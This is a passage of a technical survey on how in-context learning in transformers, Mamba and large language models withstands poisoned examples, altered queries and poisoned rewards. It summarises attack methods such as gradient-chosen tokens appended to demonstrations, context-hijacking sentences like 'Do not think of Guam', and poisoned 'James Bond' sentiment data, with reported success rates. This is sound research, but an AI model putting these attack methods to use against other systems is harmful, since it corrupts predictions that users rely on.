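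The dependence on m is also doubtful. The analysis assumes that the trained layer performs ridge regression, but the formula for ridge regression does not contain m. If the assumption held, layers with different values of m would make identical predictions and be equally robust. The factor √(d/m) enters the proof through a separate scaling assumption. A head with m below d does restrict the matrix W, but a linear layer gains no new functions once m exceeds d + 1. In the synthetic experiments, the tolerable shift grows roughly as m to the power 0.45 for m between 4 and 1,024, which the ridge formula cannot explain. Zhang, Zhang and Liu themselves call the test with flipped labels in pretrained language models a proxy for the shifts in their theorem.

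### Mamba and recognisable outliers

When training prompts contain outliers, a model can lower its loss by learning to ignore them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?*, prove that a one-layer version of Mamba learns to ignore outliers in a classification problem. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who studied correctly labelled examples.) Mamba is an alternative to the transformer that processes a prompt in order and updates a running state.

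In Li, Lu and colleagues' model, each input is a sum of orthogonal patterns. A relevant pattern determines the label, and an irrelevant one acts as noise. Outliers also contain a marker pattern, which never appears in the query. Their labels are random in training but can follow any rule in the test prompt. Li, Lu and colleagues give the example of a poisoned sentiment dataset in which every review that mentions James Bond is labeled "positive".

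The prediction of one-layer Mamba is that of a linear transformer with an additional weight G_i on each example:

G_i = g_i · ∏_{j>i} (1 − g_j)

The gate g_j is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from column j, and the product runs over all later columns, including the query's. Setting every G_i to 1 gives the linear transformer.

Suppose clean columns have gates of 0.5 and outliers have gates of 0.01. If the prompt consists of a clean example, an outlier, another clean example and the query, the three examples have weights of about 0.124, 0.0025 and 0.25, in that order. The outlier has almost no effect on the prediction, and it barely reduces the weight of the example before it. Each clean example halves the weight of every example before it. Li, Lu and colleagues prove that training produces gates of this kind, while the linear attention part of the model selects examples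 that share the query's relevant pattern.

The guarantee for Mamba requires the test prompt to contain fewer outliers than the expected number in a training prompt. For the linear transformer, also trained on outliers, the guarantee requires that fewer than half of the test examples be outliers. The linear transformer has no gate, so examples with flipped labels count against those with correct labels, and the prediction follows the majority. As the share of outliers approaches one half, the guarantee also requires very long prompts. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the linear transformer needs 40 examples at a share of 0.4 and 4,900 at 0.49, while Mamba needs about two in either case.

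Mamba's guarantee is sometimes weaker than the linear transformer's. If training and test prompts have the same length and a quarter of the training examples are outliers, Mamba's guarantee tolerates outliers in less than a quarter of the test examples, compared with half for the linear transformer. Mamba's limit can approach 100% only if nearly all the training examples are outliers or the test prompts are shorter than the training prompts. Both guarantees rest on sufficient, not necessary, conditions, and Mamba exceeded its limit in experiments. After training with 60% outliers, it kept its error below 0.01 when nearly 80% of the test examples were outliers, while the linear transformer failed above one half. However, Mamba needs more training than the linear transformer, by a factor proportional to the prompt length.

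A tolerance above one half is unusual in robust statistics. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) makes the standard assumption that contamination stays below one half. Otherwise, an attacker could fabricate a majority that agrees on another w, and no one could tell from the data which group was genuine. Mamba can tolerate more contamination because a marker identifies the false examples. *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (2024), whose experiments Li, Lu and colleagues cite in support of their theory, made the outliers even easier to recognize, since 90% of the examples in its many-outlier task were the same dummy pair.

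Hijackers have no reason to mark their examples, and an ordinary input with a false label has no marker to close its gate. The theorem also requires the training markers in a test outlier to have coefficients with a positive sum, so it doesn't cover an attacker who subtracts a marker instead of adding it. If adding the marker moves the gate from 0.5 to 0.01, subtracting it moves the gate to about 0.99. Suppose the attacker puts one such example last, with the query's relevant pattern and the wrong label. It gets a weight of 0.495, while all earlier examples together get at most 0.005, so this one example can determine the prediction even though the gate was trained to ignore another kind of outlier.

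Li, Lu and colleagues also tested three-layer models on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, with eight examples per prompt. A quarter of the training examples and three quarters of the test examples contained the phrase "James Bond". Moving these outliers from the positions furthest from the query to the closest reduced Mamba's accuracy from 74.1% to 72.0% and the linear transformer's from 70.2% to 69.8%. Li, Lu and colleagues attribute Mamba's drop to the greater distance between the query and the clean examples. But in the formula above, an outlier with a closed gate barely affects the weight of earlier examples, so the drop suggests that the gates did not close completely on real text.

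### Random errors in transformer prompts

Transformers can still predict accurately when many labels are wrong, provided the errors are random. Flipping each label independently with probability p multiplies the expected average of y_i x_i by 1 − 2p, which is 0.6 for 20% flips and 0.2 for 40%. The expected direction stays the same, so plain averaging still works if the prompt is long enough. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) reports accurate predictions on clean queries at both noise levels. In 20-dimensional regression, *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) added random noise to the labels of randomly chosen outliers, and a transformer outperformed the baseline methods.

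Training on random errors does not necessarily teach a model to reject false examples. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026) changed 30% of the labels in a classification task to a random wrong class. The trained weights had nearly the same structure as weights trained without noise, and the paper concludes that the transformer still used the same algorithm. Random errors can also do serious damage when the task requires finding a precise boundary. In *Learning Decision-Stump Thresholds in Context* (2026), a softmax attention head finds the cut-off between two classes of numbers. Label flips near the cut-off did little harm, but flips spread randomly across the context caused large errors.

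Contaminated training seems to help most when it matches the contamination at test time. *TACTIC for Navigating the Unknown* (2026) trained a model to detect anomalies in tables, on contexts that contained unlabelled anomalies. Contamination at test time lowered the scores of most methods, but the model's lead over them grew.

### Poisoned rewards

An attacker can also learn to exploit the model while the model trains. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025) applies this approach to a transformer that makes decisions. It starts from the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which predicts the best next action from a history of actions and rewards. Altering a reward in that history is similar to a label attack.

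The simplest task is a bandit problem in which the model chooses among five actions, or arms, 500 times. Each arm has an average reward between 0 and 1, and its rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3. In the main experiment, an attacker alters 40% of the rewards on average by adding a fixed amount for each arm. A penalty discourages the attacker from making the vector of these five amounts longer than 3. During adversarial training, 200 attackers, each with its own bandit, learn to reduce the model's true reward while the model learns to use the poisoned history to choose the best arm.

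The table gives the regret, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm. Robust Thompson sampling and crUCB are bandit algorithms designed for corrupted rewards, and Sasnauskas and colleagues tuned the versions used here.

| Algorithm | Attacker trained against this algorithm | Random attack | No attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarially trained DPT | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
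| Ordinary DPT | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 92.5 | 33.9 | 10.2 |
| crUCB | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

The adversarially trained model does much better than the robust algorithms against trained attackers, but worse than both under random attack and worse than robust Thompson sampling without an attack. Part of its advantage comes from having learned the range of possible tasks. If average rewards always lie between 0 and 1, a reward of −1.5 is almost certainly false. crUCB estimates each arm's average after discarding the highest and lowest rewards. Suppose it discards 40% at each end and all the false rewards for an arm are very low. Only the lowest third of the genuine rewards then remains, and the estimate is about 0.33 too low. An attacker who also raises another arm's rewards can create a false difference of about 0.65 between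 the two, which is often enough to reverse their ranking.

Like the trained attackers, the random attack adds a fixed amount for each arm and stays within the length limit. The adversarially trained model loses 38.7 under the random attack, compared with 24.2 under the trained attackers. The trained attackers were therefore not the strongest available, and 24.2 is not a worst case. Sasnauskas and colleagues describe the ideal result of training as an equilibrium in which neither side can improve, but they do not prove that training reaches it.

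An attacker that adapts to the model's past actions is far more damaging. Against such an attacker, the model trained on fixed attacks had a regret of 88.1, about the same as crUCB's 85.1. Training against adaptive attackers reduced the model's regret to 37.1 but raised its regret without any attack from 13.8 to 21.3, though with wide error margins.

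## Adversarial pretraining against altered queries

Adversarial training can also prepare a model for the reverse of hijacking, in which the attacker alters only the query and leaves the examples clean. Researchers train a transformer on many such tasks, then ask whether it stays robust on new ones without further training. The guarantees are much stronger than for hijacking, because the attacker can shift the query only by a limited amount and the information about the task is unaltered.

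### Robust and non-robust features

*Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) starts from the distinction between robust and non-robust features in image recognition. A robust feature, such as an object's shape, is strongly related to the label, while a non-robust feature, such as a faint texture, is only weakly related to it. An image can have thousands of non-robust features. A classifier that adds them all up is accurate on unaltered images but loses that accuracy when someone shifts each feature slightly.

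Training uses d tasks, one for each input coordinate. In each task, that coordinate equals the label (+1 or −1). The others have the label's sign but a random size between 0 and λ, where λ is less than 1. The attacker can shift every coordinate of the query by up to ε.

Kumano and colleagues find the best one-layer linear transformer exactly, with all weights restricted to between 0 and 1. Write s_i for the label of example i plus the sum of its coordinates. Multiplying out their optimal weights gives these predictions:

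```
trained without attacks:        ŷ = (1/N) Σ s_i² · (sum of the query's coordinates)
trained on moderate attacks:    ŷ = (1/N) Σ s_i (x_i · x_query)
```

In the first formula, the examples contribute only a positive factor, so the standard model assigns the query to the same class whatever the examples are. This works because every feature in these tasks has the label's sign. Kumano and colleagues show that putting adversarial examples into the standard model's prompt need not make it more robust, which is also explained by the examples having no effect on the predicted class.

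The second formula does use the examples, weighting each coordinate roughly in proportion to its average agreement with the label in the prompt, so strong features count for more. Suppose robust features have size 160/255 and non-robust ones 8/255, a ratio of 20, with little variation in either. If the attacker shifts every coordinate by 16/255, the standard model fails once there are more than 18 non-robust features for each robust one, while the adversarially trained model fails only when there are more than 360.

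On pairs of digits from the MNIST dataset, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 4% to 72% and lowered clean accuracy from 94% to 93%. On CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy under attack rose from 21% to 34%, and clean accuracy fell from 68% to 64%. Kumano and colleagues set the weights to their theoretical values instead of training on these images. They also flipped the sign of any feature that did not agree with the label on average. This flipping is itself a form of learning, and it explains how a standard model that ignores its examples can reach 94% clean accuracy on MNIST.

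### Where one layer fails

Against strong attacks, the best weights are all zero. This happens once

ε ≥ λ/2 + 3(2 − λ) / (2((d − 1)λ² + 3)).

With λ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.94 for 20 coordinates, 0.76 for 100 and 0.08 for 10,000. At that point no one-layer model of this kind has a positive average margin (the label times the prediction) over the training tasks.

The tasks themselves do not cause the vulnerability, because a rule that returns the sign of the coordinate with the largest absolute value withstands any shift below 0.5, whatever the dimension. However, the proof does not cover models with negative weights, and a single linear layer is a very restricted architecture.

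### The best robust classifier

Kumano's October 2026 preprint extends the analysis to deeper linear transformers, using the pairs of Gaussian clouds described in the first section. For an input x with label y, the product yx equals Ua, where U is a random rotation, possibly with a reflection, and a is normally distributed with mean μ and covariance Σ. All tasks share μ and Σ, but each has its own U, which the model must infer from the examples. The attacker can move the query by up to ε√d.

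The robust error of a classifier is the share of queries it gets wrong when the attacker chooses the worst allowed shift for each one. The robust Bayes error is the lowest robust error that any classifier could achieve, even with full knowledge of the task. For a linear classifier whose weights are h before the rotation, the robust error is

Φ( −(μ·h − ε√d ‖h‖) / √(hᵀΣh) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The subtracted term is the most that a shift can take off the margin.

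The best weights are h = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ is the unique number satisfying τ‖h‖ = ε√d. To see why, suppose the attacker moves every query by −yτh, which is the maximum permitted distance. The centre of the positive cloud moves from μ to μ − τh, which equals Σh. For clouds centred at ±Σh with covariance Σ, the best ordinary classifier has weights Σ⁻¹Σh = h. No classifier can therefore beat h against this attack, and since no permitted attack does more damage to h, no classifier has better worst-case performance.

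If Σ is diagonal with variances v_i, the weight on coordinate i is μ_i/(v_i + τ). Without an attack, τ is zero, so a coordinate with a small μ_i can still get a large weight if its variance is very small. A stronger attack raises τ, which reduces the influence of the variances until the weights are nearly proportional to μ.

For example, let μ = (3, 1), let the variances be 4 and 1/4, and let the attacker move the query by up to 1. The condition on τ is

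τ² [ 9/(4 + τ)² + 1/(1/4 + τ)² ] = 1,

and its solution is τ = 1, because 9/25 + 16/25 = 1. The best robust weights are therefore (3/5, 4/5). The robust Bayes error is 10.3%, as the last row shows:

| Weights | Clean error | Error under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Σ⁻¹μ = (0.75, 4) | 0.6% | 19.2% |
| μ = (3, 1) | 4.8% | 12.8% |
| (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ = (0.6, 0.8) | 2.0% | 10.3% |

### Why the number of layers matters

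A linear transformer has to build these weights from averages over the examples. With unlimited examples and no rotation, the average of y_i x_i is μ and the average of x_i x_iᵀ is S = Σ + μμᵀ. Suppose layer l scales its update by a number ξ_l and changes only the label slots.

Layer 1 adds ξ₁ μ·x to the label slot of each column with input x. The query's slot then holds ξ₁ μ·x_query, and the slot of example i holds y_i + ξ₁ μ·x_i. Layer 2 averages these new slot values times the inputs, which gives μ + ξ₁Sμ, and adds ξ₂ times the result. The weights applied to the query are therefore

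```
after layer 1:    ξ₁ μ
after layer 2:    (ξ₁ + ξ₂) μ + ξ₁ξ₂ S μ
```

Since Sμ = Σμ + ‖μ‖²μ, two layers can mix μ with Σμ. Each further layer adds one more power of Σ, so L layers can mix μ, Σμ, ..., Σ^(L−1)μ. The linear combinations of these vectors form a Krylov subspace. Its dimension stops growing at r, the number of distinct eigenvalues of Σ whose eigenspaces contain a nonzero component of μ.

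The best robust weights need all r of these vectors, so Kumano requires L ≥ r. In the two-dimensional example, r = 2 and the best weights are 0.84μ − 0.16Σμ, obtained by setting ξ₁ = 2.504 and ξ₂ = −0.064. One layer of this kind can produce only multiples of μ, which have an error of at least 12.8% under attack.

One set of layers has to produce all the coefficients at once, so the ability to mix these vectors is not enough to prove that r layers suffice. In the full proof, each of the first r − 1 layers sets the correct weight for one eigenvalue and removes that component from the inputs, so later layers don't affect it. The last layer sets the weight for the remaining eigenvalue.

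### What training finds

With T training tasks and N examples per prompt, adversarial training reaches a robust error that exceeds the robust Bayes error by at most the order of

1/√T + 1/N.

This holds with any probability below one, for a constant that depends on that probability, the dimension and the other fixed quantities. The second term is 1/N because the averages over the examples have errors of order 1/√N, and near the optimum small errors in the weights matter only through their squares.

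The theorem applies to a global minimum of the training loss, which ordinary training may not find. Kumano proves that gradient flow reaches a global minimum, but only for the case of two layers and r ≤ 2 in which the final layer's matrix Q is the only part trained. The prediction is then a linear function of the trained weights plus a constant, so the loss is convex.

Standard training stays suboptimal whenever ε > 0 and r ≥ 2, even with unlimited tasks and examples, because its optimum, Σ⁻¹μ, points in a different direction from (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ. In the two-dimensional example, this leaves a permanent gap of about nine percentage points under attack. Extra depth also increases the error there. A one-layer model can only use μ and has an error of 12.8%, while a two-layer model with standard training reaches Σ⁻¹μ and has an error of 19.2%. If r = 1, standard and adversarial training give the same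 direction.

Kumano takes this to suggest that robust in-context learning requires adversarial training, at least in linear transformers, but the theorem rules out only training on clean queries. Adding random Gaussian noise of variance τ to every coordinate of the training queries would change their covariance from Σ to Σ + τI, and the optimum of ordinary training would then be (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ. The developer would have to find a suitable τ but would not need to compute any attacks.

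### Synthetic data and images

The synthetic test used d = 100, r = 10 and ε = 0.08, so the attacker could move a query by 0.8. Ten coordinates had means from 0.1 to 1.0, and the one with the smallest mean had by far the smallest variance of the ten. The other 90 had mean zero and almost no variance.

Solving the equation for τ gives about 1.02, and the best possible accuracy under attack is 77.8%. After adversarial training on 1,000 tasks with 1,000 examples each, ten-layer models reached 77.6%. Their accuracy on clean queries was 94.0%, close to the 94.3% that the formula gives for the best robust classifier. Standard training on the same data gave 98.4% on clean queries and 45.1% under attack, with large differences between runs.

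The error formula predicts that a perfect version of the standard classifier would be 99.3% accurate on clean queries but only about 5% accurate on attacked ones. The experiments showed part of this decline. As the number of examples rose from 10 to 1,000, the standard models' accuracy rose from 84.6% to 98.4% on clean queries but fell from 63.5% to 45.1% on attacked ones.

The worst shift can be calculated exactly for these linear models, so a stronger attack could not lower the figures. However, Kumano gave each layer only four trainable numbers, chosen to suit randomly rotated tasks, which makes a good solution easier to find. In a larger run with 40,000 tasks, two layers were nearly optimal even though r was 10, so L ≥ r is sufficient but not necessary.

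Kumano trained six-layer softmax transformers to distinguish two image classes from 50 examples of each, and tested them on classes that did not appear in training. The models received each image as a list of principal components, and the attacker could add a vector to this list with length up to 0.1 times the square root of the number of components. On Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, this is equivalent to changing each colour value by about 2% of its range.

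| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caltech-256 | Standard | 78.0% | 23.8% |
| Caltech-256 | Adversarial | 74.6% | 62.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Standard | 77.4% | 27.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial | 67.0% | 52.8% |

So the benefit also holds for softmax attention and real images. The comparison is slightly uneven because the adversarial models started from the trained standard models and had more training in total.

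### The cost in accuracy and examples

Kumano proves that the loss of clean accuracy persists with unlimited data whenever r ≥ 2, because standard and adversarial training have different optimal weights. Standard training stays vulnerable for the same reason.

Kumano and colleagues give a more extreme example. Suppose one robust feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, while many smaller features, each a twentieth of its size, always agree with the label. With between 21 and 319 small features, the standard model classifies every clean query correctly, but the adversarially trained model is wrong whenever the robust feature disagrees with the label.

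Robust prediction can also need more examples than clean prediction. Kumano's theorem on this covers the case where the length of μ grows like √d and the attack cancels all but a fixed amount of it. In high dimensions, one example is then enough to bring the clean error within a fixed distance of its optimum, while robust prediction needs on the order of √d examples.

For instance, with d = 10,000, unit variances, a μ of length 100 and an attacker who can move the query by 98, the robust Bayes error is Φ(−2), or 2.3%. If the model uses the average of y_i x_i as its weights, a single example gives weights about 45 degrees from μ. The clean margin is still about 71 standard deviations, so clean errors are practically impossible. Under attack, the margin is 100 cos θ − 98, where θ is the angle between the weights and μ. With ten examples, θ is about 18 degrees and the error is over 99%. It takes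 100 examples to reduce θ to about 6 degrees and the error to 6.6%.

### When the examples are altered

None of these guarantees covers hijacking. The robust error formula describes how a bounded shift of the query can affect predictions when the weights h are fixed, but the model calculates h from the examples, so an attacker who alters examples changes h.

In the one-layer setting of Kumano and colleagues, adversarial training creates this weakness to altered examples. The class the standard model predicts doesn't depend on the examples, so altering them cannot change it. After adversarial training, a false example contributes s_i(x_i · x_query)/N, which can be arbitrarily large. The attacker can flip the answer for almost any query by choosing an input whose coordinates have a large positive sum but whose dot product with the query is negative.

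The two-layer model from the Gaussian example is also easy to hijack. Its weights are 2.44m − 0.16Sm, where m is the average of y_i x_i and S is the average of x_i x_iᵀ. Suppose 999 of 1,000 examples match the true averages and the attacker sets the last one to 25μ = (75, 25) with the correct label, +1. The weights become roughly (−2.4, −0.2) instead of (0.6, 0.8), and the model misclassifies about 94% of clean queries. The one-layer model's weights are just m, so to reverse them, a single example would have to point the other way and be about 1,000 times as long as μ.

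A filter on input length would catch that example, but an attacker who controls a tenth of the prompt can use much smaller ones. Suppose the attacker sets them all to (7.5, 2.5) with the correct label +1. Each coordinate is then at most three standard deviations from the centre of its cloud, yet the model misclassifies about 93% of clean queries. More training tasks do not help, since these weights are already the best possible against altered queries.

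## Whether the results hold for large language models

A proof about linear transformers carries over to a language model only if the language model has the properties that the proof relies on. The attack in Theorem 4.1 requires a model that adds up contributions from its examples, as a gradient step does, and outputs a number. It also requires an attacker who knows the weights and the query and can choose values of any size. Li and colleagues' analysis of correctly labelled examples doesn't need large values, but it depends more heavily on gradient descent, because its error bound comes from the size and number of the steps.

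### Gradient descent in language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish the claim that some set of transformer weights carries out gradient descent on the examples from the claim that ordinary pretraining produces such weights. Von Oswald and colleagues proved the first claim by writing such weights down. The regression models in earlier sections learned from millions of prompts in the same format as the test, whereas a language model learns to predict the next word of natural text.

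The weights in the known constructions also look unlike those of real models. At the size of LLaMA-7B, the matrices that set the attention scores would be more than 99.99% zeros, but Shen and colleagues found far fewer near-zero weights in the actual model. This is weak evidence that the model computes something different, because rotating the coordinates would fill in the zeros without changing the computation.

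Their argument from order is stronger. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result whatever the order of the examples. When Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the same eight news examples in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied more than those of copies fine-tuned with stochastic gradient descent or Adam, two training methods for which order can matter. This rules out exact equivalence with batch gradient steps, but not approximate equivalence. A language model reads from left to right, so it cannot use later examples when processing earlier ones. Under that restriction, the output of even a transformer built to take several gradient steps would depend on order.

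Shen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the examples from a prompt and compared its ten likeliest next words with those of the original model reading the prompt. The two lists overlapped less than the original model's lists for two orderings of the same prompt. But the fine-tuning ran for 200 passes over at most eight examples, while the theory describes about one step per layer on a small linear model inside the network. They tried to get closer to the theory by fine-tuning only part of one layer, but nobody knows where such an inner model would be, and they could not feasibly search every possible location. They conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent "remains an open hypothesis".

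*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) re-examined a report by Dai and colleagues that examples in a prompt change a language model's internal vectors much as fine-tuning does. One of the similarity measures Dai and colleagues used can give two unrelated random changes a score of 0.25. With a corrected measure, models with random weights, which cannot learn from examples, scored about as high as the trained model (0.09 against 0.05 on one set of film reviews, 0.18 against 0.17 on another). On a second measure, which compares attention patterns, the trained model scored higher than the random ones on three of the five datasets.

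Fine-tuning also sends information from later layers back to earlier ones, which a single pass over the prompt cannot do. When Deutch and colleagues instead updated each layer from its own prediction, the average similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low. They note that this objection hardly affects the linear models, where the gradient is usually that of a simple function, not the whole network.

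Later work describes a prompt's effect as an implicit change of weights. *Learning without training* (2025) takes this approach, locating the change in the feedforward network, the part of a layer that processes each column separately. Simple algebra shows why such a description is possible. If the examples change the vector entering a weight matrix V from a to a + δ, then

V(a + δ) = (V + Vδaᵀ/‖a‖²) a,

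so the original vector and an altered matrix would give the same output. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extend the result to later layers and to layer normalisation, and checked it on linear regression. The identity holds for any δ, however, so it doesn't imply that the change reduces the error on the examples, which is what the hijacking formulas use.

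*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) studies prompts that give each example a score. It constructs attention weights that imitate a reinforcement-learning update towards high-scoring examples, although the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. In several language models, attention correlated strongly with the scores.

### Nearest neighbours

*The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) retrieved up to 30 similar texts as examples for each query, and compared the answers of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B with those of simple classifiers trained on the same examples. The language models agreed slightly more often with a nearest-neighbour classifier than with logistic regression, a linear classifier fitted by gradient descent. Agreement was high when the examples were relevant to the query and low when they were not, probably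 because the language models then relied on what they had learned in training.

This doesn't count against the one-step formula. The main nearest-neighbour classifier takes a majority vote among the retrieved examples. A second version, which performed almost identically, weights each vote by similarity to the query. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, and similarity measured by the dot product, that weighted vote is the sign of Σ y_i (x_i · x_query), which is the class predicted after one gradient step from zero weights. Logistic regression fitted to convergence is further from this formula than the nearest-neighbour vote, so the comparison is evidence against many steps of gradient descent more than against one.

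### What three small models compute

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) traced the computation inside Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Their prompts list sentences of two classes, such as pleasant and unpleasant experiences, with arbitrary labels like "foo" and "bar" that the models cannot have memorised. To find which internal vectors mattered, they copied vectors from one prompt into another that differed only in a sentence or a label, and measured how the answer changed.

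When the model reaches the query, each label's position stores both the label and the class of the sentence before it. In Qwen, about ninety attention heads (attention operations that run in parallel within a layer) then compare the query's class with the stored classes and copy the labels stored with matching ones. Gao and Gao call this a gated associative lookup. The gate is a signal that some label has occurred more than once. Without it, most of the attention goes to the start of the prompt, and the heads copy little. Another two dozen heads make the model less likely to predict the most recent label.

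The lookup resembles the one-step formula, which also weights each label by the match between inputs, but it has no evident counterpart to the later steps of gradient descent, in which the model replaces each label with the remaining error. The lookup also differs in using a softmax, so each head divides a roughly fixed amount of attention among the matching examples, however many there are. Suppose five matching examples have the correct label and an attacker adds k with the wrong one. If attention is shared equally, the net evidence is proportional to (5 − k)/(5 + k), which is 0.67 for one false example, zero for five and −0.6 for twenty. This ratio never falls below −1, whereas a plain sum would fall without limit as k grows.

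One of Gao and Gao's interventions amounts to a feature attack with ordinary text. They replaced one of six example sentences with a sentence of the other class and kept the original label. The log-odds of the correct answer fell by 0.86 to 2.05, depending on the model and the labels, so the odds fell by a factor of 2.4 to 7.8. In Qwen, replacing a sentence with another of the same class changed the log-odds by only 0.08. In a separate test, Llama's average log-odds with six examples was only 0.40, so a fall of this size could reverse its typical answer. However, in another of their measurements, the effect in Llama was only 0.23, so it is unclear whether one such example is enough.

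### True sentences and word association

In *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-2, LLaMA-2-7B, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma on factual questions without any labelled examples. GPT-2 completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", but with "Chicago" if the prompt first states that the tower is not in Chicago. It took a more elaborate context to mislead LLaMA-2-7B, and the instruction-tuned Gemma handled "not" correctly to some extent.

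Jiang and colleagues tested this systematically on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 prompts about facts, each with a true and a false answer. One attack put a sentence such as "Do not think of Guam" before the prompt up to five times, where Guam is the false answer. The other used a statement about the subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower is not located in Guam." They measured how often the false answer became more probable than the true one. In both attacks, this happened clearly more often after one added sentence, and the rate kept rising with more copies.

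The measure counts an attack as successful even if the model answers with some third word. Some of the added statements may also have been false. For example, in questions about a person's native language, the template says the person cannot speak the incorrect language, but the person might speak both.

Li and colleagues later explained context hijacking by gradient descent, whereas Jiang and colleagues had explained it by word association. In their model, every word has a list of yes-or-no features, and two words are neighbours if they differ in one feature. Attention averages the words in the context, and the value matrix turns that average into a score for every possible answer. With the value matrix they construct, an answer's score is the share of context words that are its neighbours.

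For example, if three of ten words are neighbours of "Paris" and one is a neighbour of "Chicago", the answer is "Paris". Adding a sentence with four more neighbours of "Chicago" changes the answer to "Chicago", whatever the sentence means. Jiang and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on a synthetic version of the task and found that replacing the trained value matrix with the constructed one hardly reduced accuracy.

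Taken literally, the construction does not explain the main attack. A word is not its own neighbour, so adding "Guam" raises the scores of similar words but not of "Guam" itself. The construction better fits another experiment, in which the false answer was "French" and naming only "France" also made that answer more likely.

The two explanations differ on which sentences should hijack a model. In the gradient-descent formula, an example affects the query in proportion to the dot product of their inputs, so a sentence about something unrelated should have little effect. Yet "Do not think of Guam" hijacked the models without mentioning the Eiffel Tower. Jiang and colleagues also found that "Do not think of Paris" made the correct answer more likely, as word association predicts. A model that learned from the sentence's meaning would, if anything, make Paris less likely. Both results favour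 association in these models, but they aren't conclusive, because the gradient-descent account does not specify which parts of such a sentence are the input and the label.

A sharper test would compare added sentences that share a subject and a false answer but differ in the probability the model assigns them. Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the error, so a sentence that the model already predicts well should have little effect. If the effect comes from word association, only the words matter. According to Narnoli and Surdeanu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that rare examples influence language models more than likely ones do, which suggests that the models learn from errors, though different tasks may involve different mechanisms.

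### Finite vocabularies, known weights and unknown queries

An attacker who writes text cannot make a word's vector ten times longer, and layer normalisation would undo most of the effect anyway. But with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), adding two tokens to each of eight examples still allows about 10⁷² different prompts. The attacker only has to find one that makes the wrong label more likely than the right one.

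Qiang and colleagues carried out an attack of this kind in *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*. Their attacker appends a few tokens, chosen using the model's gradients, to every example in a sentiment-classification prompt and leaves the labels unchanged. The attacker wants the model to answer "positive" for every review. The table gives the accuracy on negative reviews from SST-2 before and after the attack.

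| Model | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-6.7b | 87.8% → 0.0% | 93.8% → 2.0% | 93.0% → 0.2% |
| Vicuna-7b | 81.2% → 42.2% | 81.4% → 19.0% | 82.6% → 0.8% |
| LLaMA-13b | 76.4% → 37.8% | 88.0% → 13.4% | 90.0% → 0.0% |
| LLaMA3.1-8b | 86.0% → 73.4% | 91.6% → 8.2% | 81.0% → 0.0% |

The attack almost never failed with eight altered examples. With two, LLaMA3.1-8b still classified most negative reviews correctly, even though every example in the prompt was altered. One altered example would have been enough in the linear model, so the limit on what the attacker can write seems to matter here. More examples give the attacker more tokens to adjust, and *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) also reports that attacks are a greater threat when more examples are altered. A better search might still find an attack that succeeds with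 only two altered examples.

Unaltered examples reduce the attack's effect. When Qiang and colleagues put a few before the four altered ones, OPT-6.7b's accuracy on negative reviews recovered from 2% to 56%. But their attacker did not expect the additional examples, whereas the attacker in Theorem 4.1 takes the other examples into account and cancels their contribution.

This attack requires the weights but is meant to work for any query. The linear regression model cannot be attacked with the same goal, because reversing the sign of the query reverses the sign of the prediction, so no false example can make the model give the same nonzero answer to every query. Jiang and colleagues' attacks need no access to the weights, only a false answer and, in one version, the subject of the question. So neither kind of attack on language models requires everything the theorem's attacker knows. An attacker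 without access to a model's weights could also try examples altered to attack another model, but such attacks transferred poorly between Anwar and colleagues' largest regression models.

### Answers that are not numbers

When a question has two possible answers, the sign of the log-odds between them shows which one the model favours. Gao and Gao measured how much of the log-odds comes from the examples and how much from the meaning of the labels. For example, they labelled sentences about animals and food with the words "animal" and "food", then repeated each prompt with the two labels swapped. Across the three models and several such pairs of concepts, the examples contributed about 2.7 to 2.9 and the label meanings about 2.2 to 2.7.

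The contributions from the labels' meaning and from the examples add up to about 5 with the natural labels but nearly cancel with swapped ones, so an attacker who swaps every label leaves the model close to undecided. The model has no such protection when the labels are arbitrary words like "foo". This division between meaning and examples resembles the one between memory (β*) and examples in Li and colleagues' classifier. In the language models, though, the contribution of meaning comes largely from outside the lookup circuit, so the two parts are not just the start and end of one gradient descent.

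The theorems cover a single prediction, whereas a language model generates a longer answer word by word, and each word becomes part of the context for the next. A misleading example can therefore affect the answer many times, and so can a correction. The theorems do not determine whether a model that writes out its reasoning before answering would correct for a false example or compound the error.

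### Order, scale and newer models

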